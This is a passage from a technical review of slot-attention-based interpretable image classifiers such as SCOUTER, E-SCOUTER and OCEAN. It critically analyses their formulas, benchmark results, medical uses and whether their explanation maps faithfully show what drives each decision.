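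This solves one problem with reading the maps, because a SCOUTER model can leave empty sky out of all of them. A bright region therefore means that the patch matches the category's slot well, not just better than it matches the other slots.

Without competition, the slots no longer divide the image into objects. In a photograph of two gulls, the single gull slot can cover both birds. A bicycle in the same photograph has no slot if the model has no bicycle category. A model with 100 categories produces 100 maps for every image, most of them for things that aren't there. The categories do compete in the final softmax, but only through their total scores.

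Each slot in SCOUTER therefore stands for a category rather than an individual object. The training labels tie the slot to its category, but they don't restrict its attention to the object. If most waterbirds in the training images appear on lakes, the waterbird slot can raise its score by attending to the lake. An attention map that showed this would be a useful warning, but it could still fail to show background information that the encoder had already mixed into the bird's patches, since SCOUTER, too, works on features computed from the whole image.

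### Attention times strength

Li and colleagues display the attention values as the explanation, but the score also depends on the strengths. For example, suppose an image has two relevant places, a beak with strength 1 and a wing with strength 10, and the classifier must choose between gull and tern.

| Place | Strength | Gull's attention | Tern's attention | Added to gull's score | Added to tern's score |
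|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wing | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The gull's attention map is brightest at the beak, but the wing supplies 2.0 of the gull's 2.9 points, or 69 percent, so the map doesn't accurately show where the score came from.

But the wing adds the same amount to both scores, so the whole difference of 0.8 comes from the beak. The final softmax depends only on differences between scores, and here it gives the gull a probability of 0.69. Removing only the wing's contribution would leave that probability unchanged, while removing only the beak's would lower it to 0.50. In this case the map is a good explanation of why the classifier chose gull over tern, even though it explains the gull's score poorly.

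With slightly different numbers, the map fails at that too. Suppose the gull's attention is 0.9 at the beak and 0.3 at the wing, and the tern's is 0.7 and 0.2. The gull then scores 3.9 and the tern 2.7. The gull's map still peaks at the beak, but the wing accounts for 1.0 of the 1.2-point difference between the two scores.

The exact contribution of each patch to the choice between classes A and B is easy to compute:

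score of A − score of B = Σᵢ sᵢ (Aᵢₐ − Aᵢᵦ)

Here Aᵢₐ and Aᵢᵦ are the two classes' attention values at patch i. Plotting the terms in this sum would show which places favoured A and which favoured B. The plot needs the strengths and both classes' attention maps, all of which the network has already computed. If the strengths varied little across an image, the winning class's attention map would be close to a map of contributions to its score. Readers who see only the attention can't tell how much the strengths vary.

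In *A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis*, Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) derived the same product of attention and shared strength for a different classifier, INTR. It learns one query per category and normalises each query's attention over the patches, so the map adds up to one even for a category absent from the image. They argue that because the strengths are shared, only attention can separate the categories, so training must give the categories different attention maps, and altering the attention weights should change the prediction notably. They were replying to Serrano and Smith, who had found that removing the largest attention weight rarely changed a text classifier's decision.

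The argument is sound for the formula, but it concerns differences between maps, which a single map doesn't show. The derivation also covers only one attention step, while the full model has six layers in which the categories' vectors exchange information.

Paul and colleagues judged the maps mainly by looking at examples, and in some of these they edited the image. INTR no longer recognised a red-winged blackbird after they removed its red spots, and it classified a Baltimore oriole as an orchard oriole after they recoloured its belly to resemble that species. Such edits give much more direct evidence of what the classifier uses than a map does, but a few examples can't show how often the maps are right.

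INTR classified 71.8 percent of the CUB bird photographs correctly, compared with 83.8 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. On six of the other seven datasets, the two were within five points of each other, and on fish INTR was nine points better. INTR did nearly as well as the ResNet on a bird dataset with tighter crops, so Paul and colleagues suspect that it has trouble with small objects and complex backgrounds. *Prompt-CAM* later simplified the approach by adding one learned vector per category to a pre-trained vision transformer. It similarly argues that the correct category's vector must attend to patches that other categories' images lack.

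### Maps of why not

SCOUTER can also produce maps of the evidence against a category. The only change to the score is its sign:

score of class j = e · Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ sᵢ, where e is +1 or −1

With e = −1, no score can be above zero. Training still pushes the correct category's score above the others, so it keeps that score close to zero and makes the others strongly negative. The correct category's slot therefore learns to attend to almost nothing, and each wrong category's slot learns to attend to features that rule that category out.

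Suppose a picture shows a waterbird, and the waterbird slot has zero attention everywhere. The landbird slot has attention of 0.9 on webbed feet with a strength of 2, and 0.3 on a bill with a strength of 4. The waterbird score is 0 and the landbird score is −(0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 4) = −3, so the waterbird gets a probability of 0.95. The landbird map shows which parts of the picture counted as evidence against "landbird".

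Li and colleagues consider such maps important in medicine, where doctors need reasons for rejecting a diagnosis as well as for making one. Some of the maps for handwritten digits are easy to understand. When the model rejects "7" for a picture of a 9, the map highlights the part of the 9 that distinguishes it from a 7.

Other maps give less information about the rejected category. For a picture of a 1, the slots for all the other digits highlight the top end of the vertical stroke, which the model treats as unique to the digit 1. The explanation for why the picture is not a 3 is therefore the same as for why it is not an 8, namely that it shows a 1.

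A map also doesn't show whether an area is highlighted because a feature is present or because one is missing. When the model rejects "2" for a picture of a 6, Li and colleagues interpret the highlighted area as showing both the vertical stroke, which a 2 lacks, and the absence of a 2's horizontal bottom stroke. Both interpretations rely on the viewer's knowledge of digits.

The sign is fixed during training, so the positive and negative versions are separate networks. A "why" map from one and a "why not" map from the other therefore explain two networks that may classify the same image differently. A doctor would be wrong to read the maps as parts of one explanation. The difference formula above avoids this problem because it uses a single positive model. The terms that favour gull over tern already show why that model did not predict tern.

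The size of a category's map depends on how similar that category is to the correct one. In the positive model, the maps covered on average 4.8% of the image for the correct category, 2.6% for very similar categories and 0.4% for dissimilar ones. The negative model reversed the order, with 1.0% for the correct category and 2.0% for dissimilar ones. Both trends are sensible, but they follow largely from the formula. Since all categories share the same patch strengths, a category can get a higher total only if its slot attends more or attends to stronger patches.

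### Tests on 100 ImageNet categories

Li and colleagues tested the maps on the first 100 categories of ImageNet. Box precision is the share of a map's total attention that falls inside the box people drew around the object. The table also gives deletion and insertion test scores. Grad-CAM, the best-known alternative, uses gradients to weight an encoder's features for a chosen class. I-GOS searches for a small set of decisive pixels.

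| Method | Area | Box precision (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| I-GOS | 0.051 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 1 | 0.156 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 3 | 0.072 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 10 | 0.048 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

With the strongest area penalty, SCOUTER clearly beat Grad-CAM on box precision and deletion. However, Li and colleagues ran the rival methods on an ordinary classifier with the same type of encoder. The comparison therefore changes the network as well as the explanation, and SCOUTER's deletion score may be better simply because the network loses confidence faster.

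The insertion results are some evidence that network fragility doesn't fully explain SCOUTER's advantage on deletion. A fragile network should also do poorly at insertion, where most of the image is missing at first, but SCOUTER did slightly better than Grad-CAM there. Its advantage was only 0.05, though, compared with 0.23 on deletion, so the network may still account for much of the deletion result. Running Grad-CAM on SCOUTER itself would be a fairer test, and it is possible because every step of SCOUTER is differentiable. Removing patches in random order from both networks would show how much of the difference comes from the networks alone.

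Box precision measures plausibility, since it compares the map with a person's idea of where the object is. If a classifier recognises gulls partly by the sea, a faithful map should include some of the sea, which would lower its precision. The table shows that plausibility can improve while faithfulness gets worse. Raising λ from 3 to 10 improved box precision from 0.85 to 0.93 but nearly doubled the deletion score, from 0.14 to 0.27.

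The measures also conflict for the negative models. As λ rose from 1 to 10, their deletion score worsened from 0.20 to 0.73, while their infidelity fell from 0.0046 to 0.0014, the best of any method compared. A very faint map implies almost no change in the output, so it scores well on infidelity if the test's perturbations have little effect. The low infidelity may therefore reflect the size of the map's values more than the quality of the explanation.

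SCOUTER's transparent design had little effect on accuracy on ImageNet. With the smallest encoder, SCOUTER scored 79.9 percent at λ = 10, compared with 80.8 percent for the ordinary classifier. With a medium-sized encoder, it scored 82.4 percent, compared with 81.6 percent. On 100 bird species, however, the ordinary classifier was more accurate with every encoder, and its lead grew from 1.8 points with the smallest to 3.8 with the largest. Birds of different species share most of their visible features, so a sum of attended patches may not contain enough information to tell them apart.

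Training became unstable with more than 100 categories. Some runs with up to about 400 categories still matched the ordinary classifier, but others had very low accuracy. Li and colleagues suggested that with so many categories it is hard to find features that every image of one category has and other categories lack.

### What the area penalty changes

The penalty could help by removing unimportant regions from the map while leaving the evidence the classifier was already using, or by making the classifier use different evidence. Li and colleagues' examples suggest that it often changes the evidence. For a picture of a hen, a negative model with a small λ rejected "cock" because of the feathers on the neck. A model with a larger λ rejected it because of the wattle, the flap of skin below the beak, which covers a smaller area.

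The two models were trained separately, so the map of the wattle is not a sharper version of the map of the neck. Accuracy showed no clear trend as λ changed. Evidently, any of several sets of features is enough to recognise these categories, and the penalty steers training towards a compact one.

Designers can reasonably prefer a classifier that relies on small regions, as long as users know that the preference came from the designers. In medicine, for example, a disease may show up as faint changes across a whole retina. A strong penalty on large regions may then produce a classifier that relies on one conspicuous spot, and the map would not show that the disease is more widespread.

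A thresholding experiment shows why Li and colleagues built the penalty into training instead of trimming the maps afterwards. They took maps from SS-CAM, a method related to Grad-CAM, and kept only values of at least 0.2. This roughly halved the area, from 0.106 to 0.050, but worsened the deletion score from 0.46 to 0.78. Part of the increase may come from the test itself, because thresholding sets most pixels to the same value and the test then has no order for removing them.

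Even in training, the penalty does not guarantee that a model has stopped using the regions that disappear from its map, because it counts attention but not strength. If training halved all the attention values and doubled all the strengths, every score would stay the same and the penalty would fall by half. A dim area with high strengths can therefore still contribute a lot, like the wing in the example above. This may be one reason the deletion score worsened at λ = 10. One test would be to blur the hen's neck and see whether the model that highlights the wattle changes its answer.

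The penalty might also encourage a hidden code like the one Jethani and colleagues found in jointly trained selectors and predictors. They proved that if the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, a penalty on the number of selected features favours selecting at most one feature. L2X, which trains the two jointly, classified handwritten digits with 96.0 percent accuracy from a single pixel per image. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the selector and the predictor can also be parts of one model.

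SCOUTER has no separate predictor to learn such a code, because its score adds up strengths regardless of where they are. But its encoder could do something similar by recognising the gull from the whole image and storing the result in the feature vector of one patch, which the gull's slot would then attend to. The score would be correct and the map would be very small, but the highlighted patch need not contain the evidence. Neither paper tested SCOUTER, so it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

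### E-SCOUTER

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier*, addressed the instability with a new version, E-SCOUTER. They attribute the failed training runs to excessive attention values, which is a different explanation from the one in the original paper. Their main change divides each attention value by the slot's total plus one:

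Āᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / (Σₙ Aₙⱼ + 1)

The normalised values of a slot always add up to less than one. If the original total is small, the divisor is only slightly more than one, so faint attention barely changes. If a slot has full attention on 100 patches, each value falls from 1 to about 0.01.

With this rescaling, E-SCOUTER remained stable in training with all 1,000 ImageNet categories, while the original SCOUTER often failed with more than 200. With a ResNet-50 encoder, E-SCOUTER's positive version reached 76.0 percent accuracy and its negative version 75.2 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for an ordinary classifier. The success of such a simple rescaling suggests that the failures came more from the size of the attention values than from a lack of distinctive features.

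The division makes the maps harder to interpret, however. In the original SCOUTER, attending to another patch can never lower a category's score. In E-SCOUTER it can, because more attention in one place reduces the normalised attention everywhere else. Applying the new formula to the first version of the gull and tern example gives

gull: 2.9 / (1.1 + 1) = 1.38

tern: 2.1 / (0.3 + 1) = 1.62

The tern now wins. If the gull's slot did not attend to the beak, the gull would score 2.0 / (0.2 + 1) = 1.67 and win. Attending to the beak, the brightest place in the gull's map, therefore lowered the gull's score. In general, attending to a patch raises a category's score only if the patch's strength exceeds that score.

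The example shows only what the formula allows, since a trained network would learn other strengths and attention values. Wang and colleagues say the attention map directly shows which regions support the decision, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. They describe influence in terms of attention multiplied by feature values, while their figures show only the attention.

The next table gives some of their results for positive explanations on ImageNet. Score-CAM is another relative of Grad-CAM.

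| Method | Box precision | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.685 | 0.684 | 0.131 |
| Score-CAM | 0.713 | 0.700 | 0.124 |
| E-SCOUTER, λ = 1 | 0.720 | 0.703 | 0.137 |
| E-SCOUTER, λ = 3 | 0.739 | 0.698 | 0.123 |
| E-SCOUTER, λ = 10 | 0.746 | 0.680 | 0.118 |

The advantage on deletion is much smaller than in the original study. At λ = 10, SCOUTER's deletion score was 46 percent lower than Grad-CAM's, while E-SCOUTER's is about 10 percent lower. E-SCOUTER's insertion score is slightly worse than Grad-CAM's. The two studies used different encoders and numbers of categories, so their absolute scores aren't comparable, but the large advantage in the original study evidently depended on its setup.

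This time, deletion also improved steadily as the area penalty λ increased, whereas in the original study it was worst at λ = 10. The worse deletion in the original study may therefore not be a general consequence of small maps. Insertion worsened as λ increased, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model needing enough pixels in view before it regains confidence.

Wang and colleagues also compared the two versions on 200 categories at λ = 10. The old version was slightly better on box precision (0.752 versus 0.739) and deletion (0.113 versus 0.122), while E-SCOUTER was better on insertion, infidelity and stability under noise. These mixed results hardly support their claim that E-SCOUTER's explanations are better overall. E-SCOUTER's clearest improvement is that it can be trained on far more categories.

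E-SCOUTER's maps also take longer to produce than Grad-CAM's because E-SCOUTER updates its slots over several rounds. Including feature extraction, E-SCOUTER took about 0.21 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took 0.014 seconds.

### Medical uses

Li and colleagues tested SCOUTER on ACRIMA, a public set of retinal photographs labelled as normal or showing glaucoma. With λ = 10 for both versions, the positive version classified every test image correctly and the negative version reached 99.5 percent accuracy, compared with 98.6 percent for an ordinary classifier. The dataset is too easy to show much of an advantage, because the ordinary classifier is already nearly perfect.

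The maps highlighted small areas on blood vessels in the optic disc, where the vessels change shape as the disease enlarges the central cup. Two doctors confirmed that the regions made clinical sense. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but the doctors could not tell from the images whether the classifier had relied on the vessel shapes. The team also applied SCOUTER to hardening of the arteries and reported that hospitals were testing it.

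E-SCOUTER repeated the glaucoma test with similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured the share of the map that fell on the optic cup, which was 49 percent for the positive version and 34 percent for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, applied to an ordinary classifier. As in the original study, the two methods explained different networks.

On chest X-rays, a harder test, E-SCOUTER and the ordinary classifier diagnosed diseases about equally well. Their areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases, were 0.780 and 0.779. About 25 percent of the positive version's attention fell inside the lesions annotators had marked, compared with 19 percent for Grad-CAM++.

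Wang and colleagues present this as good agreement with medical analysis, but about three quarters of the attention fell outside the marked lesions. If the maps are faithful, the classifier uses a lot besides the lesions, perhaps including signs of how or where the image was taken. If they aren't, the classifier may be using the lesions more than the maps indicate. Box precision can't distinguish between these possibilities, but covering the lesions and measuring the change in the classifier's diagnosis would help.

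*Quantifying the Characteristics of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Movassagh, Jajroudi and colleagues, 2025) uses SCOUTER's attention in another type of classifier. The study covers two stages of diabetic eye disease, with 206 images of blood vessels in the retina. Its system, MTUNet, extracts patterns with SCOUTER's attention and then compares a new image with labelled examples. MTUNet has seven slots for two stages, so its slots don't correspond to categories. The comparison with labelled examples produces the result, so the link between map and score in SCOUTER's formula no longer holds.

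In the examples that Movassagh and colleagues show, the maps highlight areas without blood flow in the earlier stage and new blood vessels in the later one, both recognised signs of the disease. The reported accuracy of 76 percent is for a separate classifier that the team used to choose an encoder. The team did not test whether removing the highlighted areas would change MTUNet's prediction.

The deletion and insertion results for SCOUTER and E-SCOUTER come from the Osaka University group that developed both methods. No independent study appears to have repeated these tests or run other explanation methods on the same SCOUTER network.

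## Classifiers that reason over object slots

Each slot in SCOUTER stands for a category rather than an object. Another family of classifiers keeps one slot per object and adds a second stage that classifies the image from the slots. Ideally, people can read that stage as a rule. The attention map then shows which region a slot covers, and the rule shows how much that slot contributed to the decision.

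For an image with slots s₁ to s_K, the design is

class = g(a(s₁), ..., a(s_K))

Here, *a* turns a slot into a short list of named attributes, such as size and colour, and *g* computes the decision from those lists.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a rendered scene contains three objects, and "class 1" means any scene with a large cube and a large cylinder. Slot Attention produces one slot for each object, and a small network reads these attributes from them:

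| Slot | Size | Shape | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | cube | grey | metal |
| 2 | large | cylinder | red | rubber |
| 3 | small | cube | green | rubber |

Slots 1 and 2 satisfy the rule, so the output is class 1. Deleting slot 3 doesn't change the output, but if either slot 1 or slot 2 is deleted, the rule is no longer satisfied. The decision therefore depends on the large cube and the large cylinder but not on the small cube. The three attention maps don't show which objects the decision depends on.

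Deleting slots doesn't show which attribute mattered, though. A classifier that had learned a narrower rule, "a large grey cube and a large cylinder", would have the same maps, give the same answer and react the same way to all three deletions. Changing "grey" to "blue" in the table would reveal the difference, because only the narrower rule would stop matching.

Deleting a slot can also fail to reveal its importance if another slot supplies the same evidence, such as a second large cube in the scene. The same problem can occur when deleting decisive words from a review.

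### Reading attributes from slots

Most systems learn to read attributes as Locatello and colleagues did in their property-prediction experiment, by pairing each slot with one labelled object. The pairing fails when a slot covers two objects or half of one. *Neural Slot Interpreters* (Dedhia and Jha, 2024) instead matches each labelled object to the most similar slot during training, so several objects can share a slot. This suits crowded photographs, but deleting a shared slot removes several objects at once.

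The attributes can also be wrong. If the network classifies the red cylinder as a cube, the rule fails, but a viewer can see the mistake by comparing the table with the picture. A bare attention map wouldn't reveal the mistake because it would look the same either way. The table doesn't show why the mistake happened, though leaked context could be the cause.

On the other hand, a table of attributes limits how much leakage can affect the decision, because information about the background can only get through by changing an entry. Yes-or-no entries can carry very little of this information. Probabilities can carry more, since the difference between 0.93 and 0.97 for "metal" could reflect something about the scene that has nothing to do with metal.

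### A false cue in the right object

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a dataset to detect classifiers that use the wrong attribute of the right object. They named it CLEVR-Hans, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. It contains rendered scenes of simple solids, with 3,000 training images per class. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes.

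| Class | True rule | False cue in training and validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large cube and large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | Small sphere and small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | Large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | None |

In the test images, the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. A classifier that relies on these false cues therefore does well on the validation images but badly on the test images. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with false cues, and some of its rules involve counting or position.

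Heat maps are little help here because the cue and the real evidence occupy the same pixels. Stammer and colleagues trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour. Its accuracy was 100 percent on the training images but only 23 percent once the colours changed. In one example, the network labelled a zero as a nine because the zero had the nines' colour. The Grad-CAM map correctly highlighted the zero but did not show that colour was the problem. A slot attention map over a grey cube has the same limitation.

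Their classifier starts with a Slot Attention module pretrained on labelled CLEVR scenes to predict attributes. The module turns each image into a table like the one above, with positions added. A Set Transformer, a network whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, then predicts the class from the table.

The Set Transformer is not a rule that anyone can read, so the team explains it with a gradient method called Integrated Gradients. If z is the table and zⱼ one of its entries,

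importance of entry j = zⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂g(αz)/∂zⱼ dα

The calculation raises all the entries together from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each one along the way. The system then displays attention maps only for slots with an important entry, whereas ordinary slot maps are not filtered by importance.

But the importance scores are less informative than a rule would be. Let c be 1 if there is a large cube and d be 1 if there is a large cylinder. A classifier that computes c × d needs both objects, while one that computes 0.5c + 0.5d outputs 0.5 when only one is present. When both objects are present, Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each in both classifiers. Deleting the cylinder's slot distinguishes them, since the output falls to 0 in the first classifier and to 0.5 in the second. The formula also gives every zero entry an importance of zero, so it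 can't show that a classifier relied on the absence of something.

### Correcting the model

Stammer and colleagues let a user correct these explanations. The user marks the table entries that should matter, and training penalises the squared difference between those marks and the model's importance scores. For comparison, they corrected a convolutional network by penalising differences between its Grad-CAM maps and the outlines of the relevant objects. The table shows accuracy in percent.

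| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Convolutional network, corrected | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Slot model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Slot model, corrected | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, directing the convolutional network to the right objects barely helped, as expected, because the false cue is part of those objects. Correcting the attributes closed almost half of the slot model's gap between validation and test. When given true attributes instead of those read from slots, the corrected decision stage was almost perfect, so most of the remaining errors came from misread attributes.

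The comparison favours the slot model because its Slot Attention module had learned from attribute labels for every object. In addition, the "user" was a program that supplied the exact class rules. Real users would rarely know the full rule, and if they did, they could write it down.

The team also tried a more realistic correction, a single instruction never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0 to 83.5 percent, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 percent. Since the classes are the same size, the average for the other two must have fallen from about 96 to about 83 percent. Results varied a lot between runs, but it seems forbidding one cue can disturb decisions that never depended on it.

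### Arguing from past cases

SAA-CBR replaces the Set Transformer with a decision stage that people can follow. Its designers, de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, use Slot Attention trained by reconstruction, plus small networks that learn the attributes from object labels. The decision then works as follows:

1. The system combines attributes into features such as "large cube".
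2. It compares the image with stored cases, each of which has a list of features and a class. The cases are typical examples that a clustering algorithm computed from the training images.
3. It discards every case that has a feature the image lacks.
4. It starts from a default class. A remaining case with a different class overrides the default, and a more specific case can override that one in turn.

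In the earlier three-object scene, class 1 is the default. One stored case has a large cylinder and belongs to another class, so it overrides the default. A more specific case has both a large cylinder and a large cube and belongs to class 1, so it overrides the first case. The classifier therefore predicts class 1, and the chain of cases is the explanation.

Deleting slots has a less obvious effect here than with a simple rule. Without the large cube, the more specific case no longer applies, and the answer changes to the other class. Without the large cylinder, neither case applies, and the answer stays at class 1 by default. A deletion test alone can therefore miss a slot that is part of the reasoning, because deleting it may not change the answer.

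The next table compares accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 and on a version of CLEVR-Hans7 that omits the class that depends on objects' relative positions. OC-NAL is an earlier system that learns logical rules from slots.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7 (modified), test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 29.4 |
| Slots with a small network | 55.0 | 53.0 | 58.3 |
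| OC-NAL | 66.9 | 68.8 | 15.8 |
| SAA-CBR | 75.6 | 75.1 | 62.9 |
| Stammer and colleagues' model | 98.9 | 82.4 | 91.3 |

SAA-CBR's accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 fell by only half a percentage point when the false cues disappeared, while that of Stammer and colleagues' uncorrected model fell by 16. De Olim Gaul and colleagues take this as a sign that arguing from cases leads to more general rules. The choice of features may be just as important. A system that stores "large cube" without its colour can't use the grey cue, and accuracy fell to 54.7 percent when the team left out the combined features. Stammer and colleagues' model was still more accurate than SAA-CBR on both test sets.

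SAA-CBR's explanations can also be hard to read. For CLEVR-Hans3, it separates one class from the rest using 900 stored cases, then separates the other two using 500. De Olim Gaul and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to interpret large sets of arguments. OC-NAL could learn its rules from no more than ten examples per class, which probably explains why it failed on the larger dataset.

### Agents that choose the evidence

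OCEAN, a system from 2025, makes its decision from a few selected slots. In *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, Teoh, Glocker and colleagues describe a game between two agents, which are small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The agents take turns picking a slot and naming a class. In the main version, the game ends when both name the same class with more than 70 percent confidence. Both agents receive a higher reward when they give the true class a higher probability, which encourages cooperation.

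The explanation is the list of chosen slots, in order, with the class each agent predicted at each turn. Games on CLEVR-Hans typically lasted two to four turns. The part of each agent that predicts the class receives only the chosen slots, so the other slots have no direct influence on the answer, which is a stronger guarantee than a heat map can give.

But the part that picks the slots processes all of them before the game starts, which could allow the kind of hidden code that Jethani and colleagues described for selectors and predictors. Each chosen slot also comes with its number, so an agent could, for example, pick slot 3 to signal class 2, whatever slot 3 contains. Teoh and colleagues don't report a test for this. One could test it by shuffling the slot numbers after the selection and seeing whether the answers change.

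Accuracy was well below that of simpler classifiers. In the table, "Slots with a small network" predicts directly from the slots. Multi-dSprites is the set of flat shapes from the 2020 Slot Attention experiments, relabelled with rules about the objects.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Slots with a small network | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3, validation | 93.1 | 86.6 | 78.5 |
| CLEVR-Hans3, test | 60.9 | 85.6 | 52.6 |
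| CLEVR-Hans7, test | 83.5 | 86.7 | 70.2 |
| Multi-dSprites | 83.2 | 92.7 | 79.8 |

On the CLEVR-Hans3 test, the agents agreed on a class in 97 percent of games but were right in only 53 percent, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Teoh and colleagues suspect that the slots mix attributes such as colour and shape, which makes it hard to ignore a false cue. This can't fully explain the errors, because the small network on top of slots lost only one point when the cues disappeared.

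The same kind of simple slot classifier scored 53.0 percent on this test in de Olim Gaul and colleagues' study and 85.6 percent here. The training evidently differed greatly, so accuracy figures on CLEVR-Hans from different papers are not comparable.

### What the user study measured

Teoh and colleagues also asked people to compare OCEAN's explanations with those of established methods, including LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, and Gradient SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution from gradients. Participants guessed the predicted class from the explanation alone, then rated six statements from 1 to 5, such as "The explanation was easy to interpret without prior technical knowledge". LIME had the next-best ratings after OCEAN.

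| Method | Correct guesses, Multi-dSprites | Correct guesses, CLEVR-Hans7 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 100% | 100% | 4.5 |
| LIME | 92% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 73% | 96% | 3.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 65% | 100% | 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM on the slot classifier | 85% | 81% | 3.2 |

The ratings measure plausibility. OCEAN shows a few complete objects, which are easier to recognise than a blurred heat map, and this would be true even if the agents were using a hidden code. The guesses are somewhat better evidence, since they show that people could connect the explanation with the output. But the methods explained different networks, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants. Testing faithfulness would require changing the chosen objects and checking whether the answer changes.

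OCEAN, SAA-CBR and Stammer and colleagues' slot model have been tested only on computer-generated scenes, where, unlike in photographs, a few attributes fully describe every object.

### Slots as a concept memory

Concept-Centric Transformers (2024) work on photographs by replacing named attributes with learned concepts. Hong, Park and Pavlic, in *Concept-Centric Transformers*, use Slot Attention to gather an image's features into a set of concept slots. Each patch then attends to these slots, and the score of class i is a sum over them:

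score of class i = Σ_c γ_c β_ci

Here γ_c is the average attention that the patches give to slot c, and β_ci is that slot's support for class i. Their product, γ_c β_ci, is exactly how much slot c adds to the score for class i. Because β_ci depends on the slot's content, which changes from image to image, a concept has no fixed weight for a class. A map of the attention also leaves out β_ci, much as SCOUTER's maps leave out patch strength.

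The attention is trained to match human annotations in some of the experiments. Where annotations exist, the loss includes the term

λ‖A − H‖²

A is the attention between patches and concepts, and H is the pattern specified by the annotations, such as attention between the patch showing a bird's eye and the concept "eye colour". Hong and colleagues describe training A to match H as building in plausibility. A close match therefore shows that training worked as intended, but is not evidence that the annotated features are sufficient to explain the decision. In experiments without annotations, λ is zero.

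On 200 bird species, the best model scored 91.2 percent with human annotations of where to attend and 90.9 percent without them, which suggests that the annotations make little difference to accuracy. On the first 200 ImageNet categories, where no annotations were available, a smaller version scored 83.7 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for the same encoder without concepts. The design therefore did not reduce accuracy on these tasks.

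The learned concepts often aren't objects. One bird concept covers the beak and upper body, and another covers the whole bird. In the ImageNet examples, one concept marks out hens by highlighting the background around them. Someone has to look at many images to name such a concept, and the name may not cover everything the slot contains.

### Objects from a detector

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) gets its objects from a pretrained model, either the detector Mask R-CNN or the segmentation model SAM, instead of from slots. The system crops the image to each object and uses CLIP to describe every crop, and the whole image, as a short list of weighted words such as "pelican" or "broccoli". It combines the lists and passes them to a linear classifier, which multiplies each word's strength by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score.

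Cropping before encoding works much like early masking, although a rectangular crop still includes some background. The linear classifier is the easiest decision stage in this group to interpret. Steinmann and colleagues tested it on photographs, including a new benchmark, COCOLogic, whose ten classes follow logical rules such as "a cow, horse or sheep, and no person".

| Model | Pascal VOC | COCOLogic |
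|---|---|---|
| Words from the whole image only | 82.4 | 58.8 |
| With objects from SAM | 84.4 | 62.4 |
| With objects from Mask R-CNN | 85.8 | 68.8 |
| CLIP with an unreadable classifier | 89.6 | 66.0 |

Using objects helped most on COCOLogic, where the interpretable model even beat the uninterpretable one. Mask R-CNN had an advantage on this dataset because it had learned to detect the COCO categories that define the classes.

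How the system combines the lists determines whether anyone can trace a word back to an object. Suppose "pelican" has a strength of 0.6 in one crop, 0.5 in another and 0.4 in the whole image. If the system keeps only the highest value, deleting the first pelican lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5. If the system adds the values, the total falls from 1.5 to 0.9. Keeping the lists separate preserves the link to each object, but it lowered the best COCOLogic score from 68.8 to 66.3 percent.

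Deleting both crops still leaves the 0.4 from the whole image. Without the whole-image part, accuracy on Pascal VOC fell from 85.8 to 77.5 percent. A test that deletes objects would therefore understate their role unless it also removed them from the whole image. Steinmann and colleagues also report some misleading associations. For instance, people appear in many photographs labelled "snow field", so the classifier can learn to treat a person as evidence of a snow field, though the word list makes this visible.

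### Deleting slots in photographs

Behrad and colleagues ran the most direct deletion test of object slots on photographs, using their composition classifier, whose graph network combines seven slots. They set slots to zero one at a time, in order of the attention the graph network gave them, and recorded the fall in the predicted probability. Deleting the slot with the highest attention lowered the probability by 0.180 on average, compared with 0.037 for a random slot. If the random slot was equally likely to be any of the seven, deleting one of the other six must have lowered the probability by about 0.013 on average.

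This is good evidence that the graph network's attention identifies the slot that matters most. But it concerns the weights between slots, not the Slot Attention maps. The test also doesn't control for slot size, and a slot that covers most of the photograph might have the largest effect regardless of its attention.

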